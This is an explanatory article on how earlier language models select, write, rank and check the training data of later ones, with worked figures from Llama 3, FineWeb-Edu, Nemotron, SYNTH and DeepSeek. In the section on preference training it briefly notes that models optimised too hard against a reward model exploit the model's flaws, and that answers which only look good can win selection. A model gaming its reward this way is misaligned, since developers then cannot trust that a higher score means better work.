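# How earlier language models train later ones, and what this means for control of model quality

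## How one language model comes to train the next

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to predict the next word from a very large amount of text. Until a few years ago, people wrote nearly all of that text, but a good part of it now comes from other language models. Developers use an existing model to select web pages, write example answers, compare answers or check them, and then train a new model on the result. The new model can do the same job for its own successor, so *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) describes the practice as a loop. A model's quality therefore depends partly on the model before it, and on how carefully the developer sorts that earlier model's output.

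### The stages of training

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer runs the model over trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from the web, and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the token that came next. The result, called a base model, has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but only continues text. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a base model given a question about the capital of France may continue with a question about the capital of Germany.

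All training after pretraining is called post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to reproduce the answers token by token, using the same kind of objective as in pretraining. This teaches the model to respond to a request instead of continuing its text.

Preference training teaches the model which of two answers is better, which imitation cannot do because it shows the model only one answer at a time. In the older form, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a reward model to predict their choices as a score. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because the reward model only approximates human judgement and optimizing too hard for its score will exploit its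 flaws. Direct preference optimization omits the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Where a program can test an answer, as in mathematics or coding, the test can supply the reward.

Distillation can occur at more than one of these stages. In the strict sense, a student model learns to match the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to every possible next token, which requires access to the teacher's internals. Often the developer has only the teacher's text. Van Duijn and colleagues show that distillation then reduces mathematically to ordinary supervised fine-tuning on that text. Most people in the field call this distillation too.

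### The loop

A little notation keeps the variants apart. Call the current model M_t. It answers a set of prompts P, and a filter V keeps some of the outputs and throws away the rest. The developer mixes what survives with human data H and trains a base model B on the mix:

D_t = the pairs (x, y) with x from P, y written by M_t, and y accepted by V

M_(t+1) = train(B, D_t + H)

The B in the second line means that training restarts from a base model. M_t then influences its successor only through the data, and anything V discards is lost. A developer can instead continue training from M_t itself, in which case M_t's behaviors carry over whether or not they appear in D_t.

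As written, the two lines describe a model that produces text. M_t can enter the process in four ways:

- It selects text. The words are human, but M_t (or a small classifier that copies its judgements) decides which of them the next model reads.
- It writes text, from whole documents to single answers.
- It ranks answers, so that its choices take the place of a human rater's.
- It checks answers, which makes it part of V.

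Training Meta's Llama 3 models involved all four. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) describes how Llama 2 judged web documents, successive versions of Llama 3 wrote answers, and a reward model built on the Llama 3 base picked the best of 10 to 30 candidate answers. Llama 3 also wrote unit tests (small programs that check other programs) for its own code.

### Origins in 2022

Two papers from 2022 contain most of the idea. In March, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out in *STaR* to teach a model to reason in steps without paying people to write the steps. They gave GPT-J, a freely available base model with 6 billion parameters, a set of questions with known answers, and put ten examples of step-by-step reasoning in the prompt. GPT-J wrote its own reasoning and an answer for every question, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the cases where the answer was right. The fine-tuned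 model then wrote the reasoning and answers for the next round. In each round the researchers started training again from the original GPT-J to avoid overfitting, and they continued until accuracy stopped rising.

In the basic loop, a question that the model gets wrong contributes nothing to training, so the model stops improving once it can't solve any new questions. Zelikman and colleagues got past this by giving the model the correct answer as a hint, asking for reasoning that leads to it, and deleting the hint before training. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, GPT-J scored 60.0% when trained directly on the answers, 68.8% with the loop, and 72.5% with the loop and hints. A fine-tuned GPT-3, about thirty times larger, scored 73.0%. The loop also helped on school mathematics, though scores were very low, at 10.7% with it and 5.8% without it.

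The filter in this experiment checks only the final answer. With five options, a model that guesses is right one time in five, and the bad reasoning behind each lucky guess goes into the training set. Zelikman and colleagues found that drawing more varied samples made this worse, because the model reached more right answers through wrong reasoning, and training on them hurt performance. They also could not get the loop started with the weaker GPT-2, even on arithmetic. M_t has to be right more often than chance before V can select samples worth training on.

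*Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, December 2022) aimed to produce a model that follows instructions of all kinds, where no answer key exists. The researchers and their labmates wrote 175 tasks by hand. At each step they showed GPT-3 eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two by GPT-3, and had it write new ones, followed by inputs and answers. They filtered out instructions worded too much like existing ones, along with malformed or contradictory examples. The pool grew to 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked examples, and the researchers fine-tuned the same GPT-3 on them. On 119 unfamiliar tasks, its score, which measures overlap with reference answers, rose from 6.8 to 39.9. An early version of InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained with human annotations and private user data, scored 40.8.

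That filter does not check whether an answer is correct. When one of the researchers reviewed a random sample of 200 examples, only 58% had an acceptable answer and 54% were valid in every part. The data probably helped so much because untuned GPT-3 mostly produced irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop where it should, and even a wrong answer in the right form teaches a model how to structure a response. Wang and colleagues offer much the same explanation. The result is not evidence that a model can learn new facts from its own errors.

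In the same year, the AI company Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which a model also supplies the preferences by comparing answers against a written list of principles.

### Three things called a generation

Strictly speaking, a generation is one model in a chain where each model helps produce the next one's training data. People use the word for at least three different situations, and results from one often don't hold in another.

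The most familiar case is one release helping to train the next. Llama 2 (2023) contributed to Llama 3 (2024) largely by helping to select its training data. Developers described what they wanted, Llama 2 labelled sample pages accordingly, and small classifiers trained on those labels scored web text in bulk.

Earlier versions of a model can also help train later ones within a single release. The Llama Team ran six rounds of post-training on Llama 3, each time sampling new answers from the latest versions of the model. The phrase "trained on its own output" usually refers to rounds like these, carried out over weeks or months on one product with no new pretraining in between.

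In the third case, a large model helps train smaller models in the same family. Llama 3 came in three sizes, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and the developers used the largest to improve the other two. Nobody expects the smaller models to surpass the largest, so the standard for success is much lower. Training on code data from a larger, more competent model significantly improved the two smaller models. In early experiments, training the 405-billion-parameter model on its own unchecked output did not improve it and sometimes made it worse.

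The data may also come from a model outside the family. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a recent set of open models, lists DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, both from other developers, as the main generators of its fine-tuning data. M_t can still stand for whichever model writes the data, but the chain now passes between companies, and the student's developer has no control over how the teacher was made.

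### What else changes between generations

If M_(t+1) is better than M_t, the improvement may come from the data from M_t, or the developer may have changed the base model, the human data or the amount of computation.

From Llama 2 to Llama 3, all three changed. The pretraining text grew from 1.8 trillion tokens to about 15 trillion, and training the largest Llama 3 model took almost fifty times as much computation as training the largest Llama 2 model. Llama 3 is much stronger, but that comparison is almost no help in judging how much Llama 2's sorting contributed. Comparing rounds within a release is closer to a fair test, since the base model can stay the same. But the Llama Team collected new human preferences in every round and gave annotators harder prompts as the model improved, so people kept adding information to the training process.

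STaR separates the model's own contribution from other factors more clearly than either. It keeps the base model, questions and answer key fixed while the set of reasoning examples produced by the model changes. But it also lengthens fine-tuning by 20% each round, and its filter uses human information from the answer key every time, even if no person looks at the outputs. Claims that models improve themselves therefore require holding the base model, human data and computation constant, or at least measuring how much each contributes.

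### Why developers do it

The most obvious reason to use a model instead of human annotators is price. Lambert puts the 2026 cost of one human preference judgement at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and the cost of one from a strong model at less than a cent. A team can therefore throw away most of what a model produces and still spend less than it would on human judgements.

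Annotators who can write correct solutions to hard programming problems are also scarce. When the Llama Team found weaknesses in Llama 3's coding, they chose synthetic data over intensive human annotation partly because synthetic data is not limited by the annotators' skill. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* that once a model matches its human supervisors in some field, their feedback may no longer carry enough information to improve it. This argument is stronger where a test or a proof can replace the human judge than where the judge's opinion was the only standard.

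Developers also use model-written data because they need more text than they can pay people to write. The recipe behind the first ChatGPT-style models used around 10,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning, mostly written by people. By Lambert's figures, Alpaca, a well-known synthetic dataset from 2023, had roughly 10 million tokens, and OpenThoughts 3, a 2025 dataset of worked reasoning, had around 10 billion, more than any annotation budget could cover. For pretraining, van Duijn and colleagues cite a projection that developers will have used up all public human-written text by about 2028.

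People are still involved in the process. Lambert finds that model-written answers have largely replaced human-written ones in supervised fine-tuning, but leading laboratories still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage, and benchmarks still need people to establish the right answers.

### Model text that nobody chose

In the cases so far, a developer chose to use a model's output and could filter it. Text from earlier models also gets into training data by accident, through the web. The Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained the base model behind its R1 reasoning model on ordinary web pages and e-books, without deliberately adding synthetic data. But *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that some of the web pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the base model may have picked up knowledge from those models indirectly.

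In the notation, this text is part of B, or is mistaken for human data in H. Any V it passed through did not check who wrote it, and it comes from many models, most of them unknown to the developer. This matters for model collapse, in which models repeatedly trained on unselected model output gradually lose rare content and then accuracy.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in August 2026 about 24% of web pages with a reasonable amount of text contained passages that a model had written or edited. The estimate is based on 5.1 million pages sampled from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers train on, and is corrected for the detection software's errors. Since January 2025 the share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year, nearly double the earlier pace. Because it counts pages in the crawl before any developer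 has cleaned it, it is only a rough guide to the share of words in a finished training set. The share is 11.6% among the few hundred most heavily linked sites and 27.5% among the least linked, which are mostly small businesses and personal pages, so a developer who favours heavily linked sites will take in less of this text.

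## Earlier models selecting and writing pretraining text

Pretraining uses far more text than any other stage, so a model that selects or writes this text affects most of what its successor learns from. In an early large-scale example, Llama 2 helped select the pretraining text for Llama 3. Meta (2024) explained that earlier Llama models had proved "surprisingly good at identifying high-quality data".

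### Llama 2 as Llama 3's filter

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes how the Llama Team cleaned web pages before using Llama 2 to assess their quality. The team removed adult sites and sites full of personal data, extracted the text from each page's code, deleted duplicates, and applied hand-written rules against repetitive or garbled pages. Llama 2's chat model then labeled a sample of the cleaned pages based on the team's description of quality. The team trained DistilRoberta, a small and fast language model, to predict those labels and used it to score every document in the corpus. The team could use these scores to decide which documents to keep.

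This was one of several filters the team tried. Another was a simpler classifier that estimated whether Wikipedia would cite a page.

The team also used Llama 2 to label pages for specialized code and reasoning classifiers. They adjusted the prompts to pick out pages with mathematical deduction, scientific reasoning, or code mixed with prose, then trained more DistilRoberta models on the results. Because code and mathematics differ greatly from ordinary prose, the team also used separate text extraction and rules for these pages. For languages other than English, a classifier built on Llama 2 ranked pages by quality. The team chose the overall mix through experiments on small models, not through the classifiers, and settled on roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text.

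Using a small classifier saves computation. A language model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token it reads, and about six for every token it trains on. Reading 15 trillion tokens with a 70-billion-parameter model, the size of the largest Llama 2, would therefore take nearly three times as much computation as pretraining the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on them. DistilRoberta is several hundred times smaller than the largest Llama 2, and the large model only has to label enough pages to train it.

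### What selection is worth

The Llama Team compared different filter settings, but their account of the filter gives no figure for how much it helped. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) published a test of the same method in *The FineWeb Datasets*. They started with FineWeb, 15 trillion tokens of cleaned web text, and had the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They prompted Llama 3 to focus on primary and middle school teaching because it otherwise tended to favour highly technical pages, such as research abstracts. They then trained a small classifier to predict the scores and used it to rate all of FineWeb, which took 6,000 GPU hours. The pages that scored 3 or more became FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of 1.3 trillion tokens.

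To measure the effect, they trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each dataset. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects where guessing would score 25%, the score rose from 33% to 37%. On ARC, a set of school science questions, it rose from 46% to 57%. These are large gains for a change that adds no text or computation to the training run itself.

The small classifier was far from a perfect copy of Llama 3. Its F1 score, which combines missed pages and false alarms, was 82% on pages it had not seen. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) may explain why a rough copy is good enough. It studied classifiers trained to recognize text like a chosen set of good examples, and found that they help by removing bad pages. The pages they keep don't particularly resemble the good examples.

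Strict filters leave little text for a long training run. The filters for FineWeb-Edu and a rival dataset, DCLM, each remove about 90% of the original web text, and about 80% of what remains is near-duplicate text. A developer who wants 15 trillion tokens would have to repeat the same pages many times, and repetition brings diminishing returns after about four passes. Like FineWeb-Edu's filter, DCLM's depends on an earlier model, though less directly, because it selects text that resembles a collection made up mostly of GPT-4 conversations.

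In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) at the chipmaker NVIDIA set out to keep more pages. They combined three classifiers and gave each page the highest of its three scores. Two of the classifiers were trained on scores from Mixtral 8x22B and NVIDIA's own Nemotron-4 340B, and the third was DCLM's. They left out FineWeb-Edu's classifier for licensing reasons, because Llama 3 had produced its training labels. Combining classifiers made sense because model-based filters often disagree. In one snapshot of the web, FineWeb-Edu's and DCLM's classifiers agreed on only 10% of the pages that at least one of them rated highly.

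The researchers also stopped applying hand-written rules to pages that the classifiers rated highly. In a test of this change, the MMLU score rose from 54.1 to 57.5, while the average on other tests barely moved.

An 8-billion-parameter model trained for 1 trillion tokens scored 59.0 on MMLU with the highest-quality 1.1 trillion tokens of the Nemotron-CC dataset, and 53.4 with the DCLM dataset. Selection explains only part of the gain, since nearly half of the Nemotron-CC subset is question-and-answer text written by a model. When Su and colleagues compared only the classifiers, a model trained on text chosen by Nemotron-CC's combined classifier scored 56.4 on MMLU, and one trained on text chosen by DCLM's classifier scored 56.0. But the combined classifier marked 25% of the tokens as high quality, compared with 11% for DCLM's, so its main benefit was more usable text of about the same quality.

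Nemotron-CC's larger supply of text is meant for longer training runs. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, nearly half of them from Nemotron-CC, scored 70.3 on MMLU. Llama 3.1 8B, which has the same size and was trained on the same number of tokens, scored 65.3. Averaged over ten tests, the difference was only half a point (64.7 against 64.2). These results are good evidence that Nemotron-CC can support a competitive model, but weaker evidence that it is better than Meta's private data, because the rest of the training data also differed.

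Su and colleagues describe their aim as a "learned flywheel", in which better data produces better models, which then produce better classifications and better synthetic text. This is the loop from M_t to M_(t+1), and their experiments cover one turn of it.

### Models that write or rephrase the text

Filters can only select from text that already exists. Microsoft's phi models were an early attempt to get around this limit by having a model write the text. *It's All Training* (2026) recounts that phi-1.5, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained mostly on synthetic textbooks, matched the scores of much larger models. Such data tended to lack variety when it came from a single kind of prompt, and later phi models went back to including selected web pages.

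Rephrasing requires a less capable model because the facts come from an existing page and only the form changes. Maini and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model with 1.8 billion parameters can rephrase adequately, and follow-up work found little benefit from using models larger than about 3 billion parameters. The rephrasing model can therefore be much weaker than the model trained on its output.

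Su and colleagues used Mistral NeMo, a 12-billion-parameter model, to produce the 1.9 trillion synthetic tokens in Nemotron-CC. The model rewrote low-quality pages in the style of Wikipedia to remove errors and clutter. It turned high-quality pages into questions and answers, lists of facts, and condensed passages, so that a later model would train on the same knowledge in several forms instead of on repeated text. The researchers gave it short segments because it oversimplified long ones.

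Rewriting the poor pages raised the average score from 52.5 to 54.0, but MMLU fell from 48.2 to 47.1. Replacing four of eight repetitions of the good pages with rephrased versions raised the average from 55.8 to 56.7. Su and colleagues did not check whether the rewritten text was accurate or faithful to the original, and they suggest that misinformation may explain why some scores fell. In the loop's notation, V removed fragments and formatting errors but not false statements.

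Rephrased text has since become common in pretraining data. *It's All Training* lists Kimi, MiniMax and NVIDIA models among recent releases that use it. NVIDIA's report *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a 550-billion-parameter model pretrained on 20 trillion tokens. Filtered and synthetic web text together made up about 49% of the data in the first phase of pretraining and 38% in the second.

NVIDIA also added datasets aimed at particular weaknesses. Models from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen3 family wrote much of this material. The legal collection included summaries of 5.4 million court cases and questions about contracts, court decisions and terms of service, along with regulations that no model had written. To test this collection, NVIDIA took a partly trained version of the smaller Nemotron 3 Nano and trained it on another 100 billion tokens. Adding the legal collection raised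 average accuracy on LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks, from 64.6 to 74.7. In similar tests, scores rose from 40.2 to 50.2 on a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, which asks for facts, and from 30.8 to 41.9 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

Part of these gains may come from practice with the tests' format. One of the legal sets has LegalBench in its name, and NVIDIA generated the data behind the GPQA result from the training questions of public benchmarks. NVIDIA kept the test questions out of that data, but a ten-point rise on LegalBench doesn't necessarily mean that a lawyer would find the model much more useful.

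### Pretraining on synthetic text alone

*It's All Training*, a September 2026 paper by the AI company Pleias and its academic partners, presents SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens written entirely by models, and Baguettotron, a family of models trained on it. The facts in SYNTH come from 58,698 Wikipedia articles, plus some practical and technical material.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced about 133 million tokens of examples, and the researchers fine-tuned smaller models on them. These smaller models, mostly versions of Google's Gemma 3 12B, with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B for arithmetic, then wrote the corpus. For each passage from an article, one model wrote 100 questions that varied in difficulty, style, language and supposed reader. Another model was given the passage and wrote the reasoning and answer. A fifth of the questions called for a refusal, a correction or a hedged reply,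 so that the student model would not learn to answer everything with confidence.

The main experiment compared three 600-million-parameter models with the same architecture, tokenizer and number of training steps but different pretraining data. The two models trained on existing text couldn't give valid multiple-choice answers after pretraining, so the researchers gave them, but not Baguettotron, a short round of post-training.

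| Pretraining data | Average on 22 multiple-choice tests | Average on 8 open-ended tests |
|---|---|---|
| SYNTH | 42.2 | 24.3 |
| English Wikipedia | 26.1 | 10.2 |
| Educational PDFs from the web | 25.1 | 13.5 |

A lead of 16 to 17 points on multiple choice is large, but the other two models scored close to chance. They may not have learned how to take such tests at this size and with this much training, whereas SYNTH contains many questions and answers, including multiple-choice ones. The comparison also left out FineWeb-Edu and Nemotron-CC, the kind of filtered web text that SYNTH would have to replace. Alibaba's own Qwen3-0.6B still beat Baguettotron by 4.7 points on multiple choice and 0.7 on open-ended questions, but it was trained on about 36 trillion tokens, more than 200 times Baguettotron's 158 billion.

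A comparison at equal training steps also leaves out the compute used to write the corpus. With a share of that compute included, Baguettotron took 2,379 GPU-hours, not counting the use of Gemini, while the other two took about 945 and 1,019. Each model's share falls as more models train on the same corpus.

The students learn little beyond what is in the chosen articles. When the researchers asked their largest model about 600 Wikipedia subjects outside the source articles, it declined to answer for 67% of them, compared with 20% for subjects inside. When it did answer, the share of its checkable claims that were correct fell from 82% to 62%. A comparable model trained on web text declined only 7% of the time, and its accuracy stayed at 81%. Declining to answer is useful when a model lacks the facts, but the experiment also shows that the choice of source text determines what such a model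 can learn.

### Subjects that shrink

A filter also determines what a model can know, though less visibly. If the earlier model rates a subject poorly, the later model will see little text about it. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Organize the Web*. They sorted 200 billion tokens of lightly cleaned web text by subject and format, using small classifiers trained to reproduce labels from the largest Llama 3.1 model. Then they applied the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM filters and kept the 30 billion tokens that each filter scored highest.

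| Subject | Share before filtering (%) | After FineWeb-Edu filter (%) | After DCLM filter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 8.1 | 1.6 | 8.8 |
| Sports and fitness | 7.3 | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| Social life | 4.8 | 1.3 | 4.4 |
| Games | 3.0 | 0.6 | 4.7 |
| Religion | 4.8 | 8.1 | 5.7 |
| Health | 6.5 | 14.3 | 7.6 |
| Science and technology | 4.1 | 15.8 | 8.4 |

The shares understate how much text was lost, because each filter kept only 15% of the text overall. By these figures, the FineWeb-Edu filter kept about 58% of the science and technology text and only about 3% of the entertainment text. Among formats, the share of user reviews fell from 1.9% to 0.2%, and the share of encyclopedia-style articles rose from 3.6% to 15.2%.

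Penedo and colleagues compared models trained on unfiltered FineWeb and on the filtered FineWeb-Edu by measuring perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. Filtering lowered perplexity on research papers from 32 to 23 but raised it on a general sample of Reddit from 24 to 30. It also raised perplexity from 247 to 575 on tweets in African American English, and from 99 to 192 on a matching set of tweets in white-aligned English. Filtering therefore made the model worse at informal language in general, and especially at African American English, which the model trained on unfiltered text already predicted least well.

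Much of the gain from the FineWeb-Edu quality filter comes from the subjects and formats it favors. Wettig and colleagues matched the filter's mix of subjects and formats, picked pages at random within each, and got 84% of its average gain. The same experiment with DCLM's filter recovered only 35%, so that filter depends more on differences between individual pages.

Some of this comes from the prompt rather than from Llama 3's preferences. The prompt's criterion was educational value at school level, so a filter that follows it will discard film gossip and match reports. Older filters favoured certain topics too. *AboutMe* (2024) found that filters for English pretraining text tended to favour pages about news and media over those of cleaning, beauty and insurance businesses. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* found that classifiers can also pick up unintended features, such as page length.

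Reducing a subject's share of the data is not always a mistake. The Llama Team reduced arts and entertainment in Llama 3's data because they considered it over-represented on the web. But they used a separate classifier built for the purpose, so someone could examine the decision and reverse it.

Wettig and colleagues made that decision explicit while still using a model to judge quality. They first fixed how much text to take from each subject and format, then used the filter to choose the best pages within each. With the FineWeb-Edu filter, this raised the average score from 54.2 to 56.2. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, training on text chosen by the filter alone gave a score of 56.0, below the 57.5 for unfiltered text. Fixing the mix as well raised it to 62.5.

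The researchers chose the mix by predicting which proportions would give the best combined results on MMLU and HellaSwag, so the benchmarks influenced how much text on each subject was kept. When they optimized for MMLU alone, the recommended share for sports was 0.1%.

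## Earlier models writing the answers that later models imitate

Developers now have earlier models write most of the example answers for supervised fine-tuning. Writing answers gives an earlier model more direct influence than filtering pretraining text does, because the later model also picks up its tone, usual answer length and mistakes.

### Llama 3's six rounds

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes six rounds of post-training. In each round, the best model from the previous round usually wrote 10 to 30 candidate answers to each prompt, and a reward model chose among them. For some skills, the Llama Team instead used whichever version was best at that skill. The prompts were ones that annotators had used when comparing answers. The team then fine-tuned the pretrained model on the chosen answers, other synthetic data and a small amount of human-curated data, and applied direct preference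 optimization using the latest human comparisons.

Sampling many answers to each prompt lets the next model learn from answers that the earlier one rarely produces. Suppose a model answers a hard prompt well one time in ten. The chance that at least one of 20 answers is good is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. If the reward model scores a good answer highest, the next model trains on it and may produce such answers more often, but if the highest score goes to an answer that only looks good, the next model learns from that one instead.

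People wrote very few of the answers. In the multilingual part of the data, human annotations made up 2.4% of the examples. Another 44.2% came from existing language-processing datasets, 34.6% were translations of reasoning data, and 18.8% were answers that the reward model had picked.

The team also trained specialist versions to write or collect data. For one of these, a code expert, they branched off a copy of the model during pretraining and trained it on another trillion tokens, more than 85% of them code. The code expert wrote the candidate answers to coding prompts and, together with Llama 3 itself, produced more than 2.7 million synthetic coding examples. Some were programs translated from common languages such as Python into less common ones such as PHP, and scores in the less common languages improved significantly.

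Choosing the highest-scoring answer did not remove every bad habit. In the early rounds, the team found too many emojis and exclamation marks in the data, and an overly apologetic tone. Even the best of 30 answers can open with a needless apology, and a model trained on many such answers will apologize more when it writes the next round's data. The team wrote rules to delete or edit the affected examples. For apologies, they searched for overused phrases such as "I'm sorry" and adjusted the share of examples containing them. In later rounds, they also gave the model instructions about tone, style and formatting before it wrote its answers.

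### Nemotron-4's weaker teacher

In 2024, NVIDIA began post-training Nemotron-4 340B on the output of a weaker model. The company was inspired by weak-to-strong generalization, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023, where a strong model learns from a weaker model's output and ends up better than the weaker model. This is possible if the strong model already has the relevant abilities from pretraining and mainly needs examples that bring them out.

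In the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), NVIDIA calls its own method "iterative weak-to-strong alignment". The sequence was as follows:

1. Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an open model from the French company Mistral AI, wrote dialogues and pairs of answers. NVIDIA used them to train an early checkpoint (a saved, partly trained version) of its own base model. The result was 340B-Interm-1-Instruct, which outperformed Mixtral.
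2. 340B-Interm-1-Instruct wrote a new and better set of data. NVIDIA used it to train a later checkpoint of the base model, which became 340B-Interm-2-Chat.

NVIDIA did this while pretraining was still running, and continued to generate and refine data until the final model.

Models also wrote many of the prompts. NVIDIA had Mixtral list broad topics and then subtopics, and the researchers added some of their own, for a total of about 3,000. Mixtral wrote questions about each topic and then made them more specific, because its first attempts were usually very short. To create dialogues, NVIDIA had a model play both the user and the assistant for three turns, with instructions that described the user's personality. NVIDIA deleted polite phrases such as "Thank you for" from the user's side to make it more realistic, and discarded dialogues that its reward model scored below a threshold.

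The synthetic prompts were easier than real ones. Mixtral's answers to them received higher average helpfulness scores than its answers to prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. NVIDIA therefore mixed real prompts into the data.

The whole process used about 20,000 human-annotated examples, half for supervised fine-tuning and half for the reward model and preference training. Models generated over 98% of the data. The 98% figure understates the human contribution, because the 10,000 human preference examples trained the reward model that filtered the dialogues and later ranked most of the synthetic preference data.

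NVIDIA's student models outperformed their first teacher, Mixtral, by a significant margin, and NVIDIA concluded that "the teacher model does not impose a ceiling on the student model". But the first student's base model was already better than Mixtral's before it was trained on any of Mixtral's answers. In the second step, the teacher and the base model both improved, so the gain could have come from either.

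NVIDIA says that improving either the base model or the data, while keeping the other the same, gave a stronger assistant. Measuring how much the teacher contributed would require training the later base model once on data from Mixtral and once on data from 340B-Interm-1-Instruct, then comparing the two resulting models. NVIDIA's account of the sequence gives no scores for such a comparison.

The evidence supports only the claim that a strong base model can learn how an assistant behaves from a weaker model without falling to that model's level. It does not show that a model can keep improving by training on its own answers while its base model stays the same. Llama 3's 405-billion-parameter model did not improve when trained on its own unchecked output.

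### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

DeepSeek-V3, a general assistant released in December 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, each helped to train the other.

R1's reasoning ability originally came from reinforcement learning. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek took V3's base model and rewarded it for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning in the required format, without first showing it any worked examples. The resulting model, R1-Zero, learned from answer keys and program tests instead of from a teacher. Its score on AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. But its output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek built R1 in further stages.

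Once a model could reason, DeepSeek could pass the ability on as text. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company describes how an internal version of R1 supplied the reasoning data for V3. R1's answers were accurate, but they were too long, badly formatted and prone to overthinking. DeepSeek therefore used intermediate models instead of training V3 on the answers directly:

- It trained an expert model for each field, such as mathematics or code, on two versions of every problem. One version had the original answer. The other had R1's answer, along with an instruction to reflect and verify.
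- Reinforcement learning then taught the expert to combine the two styles. After hundreds of steps, it used R1's methods even without the instruction.
- The expert wrote several answers to each problem, and DeepSeek kept the good ones for V3.

The older DeepSeek-V2.5 wrote the answers for creative writing, role-play and simple questions, and people checked them. Together with the other kind of data, these came to 1.5 million examples, according to *DeepSeek* (2025), a review of the company's models.

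V3 supplied R1's base model and judged the 66,000 pairs of answers used to train R1's helpfulness reward model. To fine-tune R1, DeepSeek collected about 600,000 reasoning examples from an earlier version of R1 that had already gone through reinforcement learning, and used V3 to screen the answers that fixed rules could not verify. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) adds that DeepSeek combined these with about 200,000 examples on other subjects, and fine-tuned V3's base model on the full set instead of continuing to train the earlier R1.

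DeepSeek also tested the effect of R1's data by training V2.5 once on ordinary short reasoning and once on data from the R1-based experts. This test was better controlled than NVIDIA's because the model being trained stayed the same.

| Training data for V2.5 | LiveCodeBench, programming (%) | Average length | MATH-500, mathematics (%) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short reasoning | 31.1 | 718 | 74.6 | 769 |
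| Data from R1-based experts | 37.4 | 783 | 83.2 | 1,510 |

In programming, the score rose six points with little change in the length of the answers. The mathematics answers nearly doubled in length, so some of the gain in mathematics probably came from using more computation on each problem.

Models from other companies later learned from R1's answers. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) lists student models built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and one built on Meta's Llama 3.1. DeepSeek fine-tuned the Qwen students on about 800,000 examples from R1. They did better than small models that DeepSeek had tried to train directly with reinforcement learning. A small model may rarely find a correct solution for reinforcement learning to reward, but it can imitate one that a larger model has found.

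### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

A student trained to imitate finished answers gets few examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. During training it always continues from the teacher's words, but in use it has to continue from its own, including any mistakes it has made.

On-policy distillation avoids this by training the student on its own text. The student writes an answer, and the teacher assigns a probability to each possible next token at every position in it. The developer then adjusts the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

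DeepSeek used this method for its V4 models. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the quantity to minimize is a weighted sum over the teachers:

L(θ) = Σ_i w_i · KL(π_θ ‖ π_i)

Here π_θ is the student, π_i is teacher number i, and w_i is that teacher's weight. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. At a single position in the text it is

KL(π_θ ‖ π_i) = Σ_a π_θ(a) · ln(π_θ(a) / π_i(a))

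where a runs over all possible next tokens.

Suppose only two words are possible at some point in a proof, "therefore" and "wait". The student gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the teacher gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The divergence is

0.8 × ln(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.6) = 0.555 − 0.220 = 0.335

If the student moves to 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence falls to 0.020, and it reaches zero when the student matches the teacher. With two teachers, the total is the weighted sum of their divergences. If the first teacher has a weight of 0.7 and a divergence of 0.335, and the second has a weight of 0.3 and a divergence of 0.10, the total is 0.7 × 0.335 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.264.

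Researchers call this the reverse divergence because the student's probabilities come first. Suppose the teacher gives two words equal probability, but the student uses one 99% of the time and the other 1%. The reverse divergence is 0.64, but it would be 1.61 with the teacher's probabilities first. The reverse form heavily penalizes a student for using words the teacher rates as very unlikely, but penalizes it less for using only one of several good options. The student's answers may therefore end up less varied than the teacher's.

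DeepSeek built V4 by first training a separate specialist model for each field, such as mathematics, coding, instruction following or working as an agent. Each specialist went through fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, with the model itself acting as judge where no simple test existed. DeepSeek then used more than ten of these specialists as teachers for a single student model. This step completely replaced DeepSeek's earlier stage of reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks.

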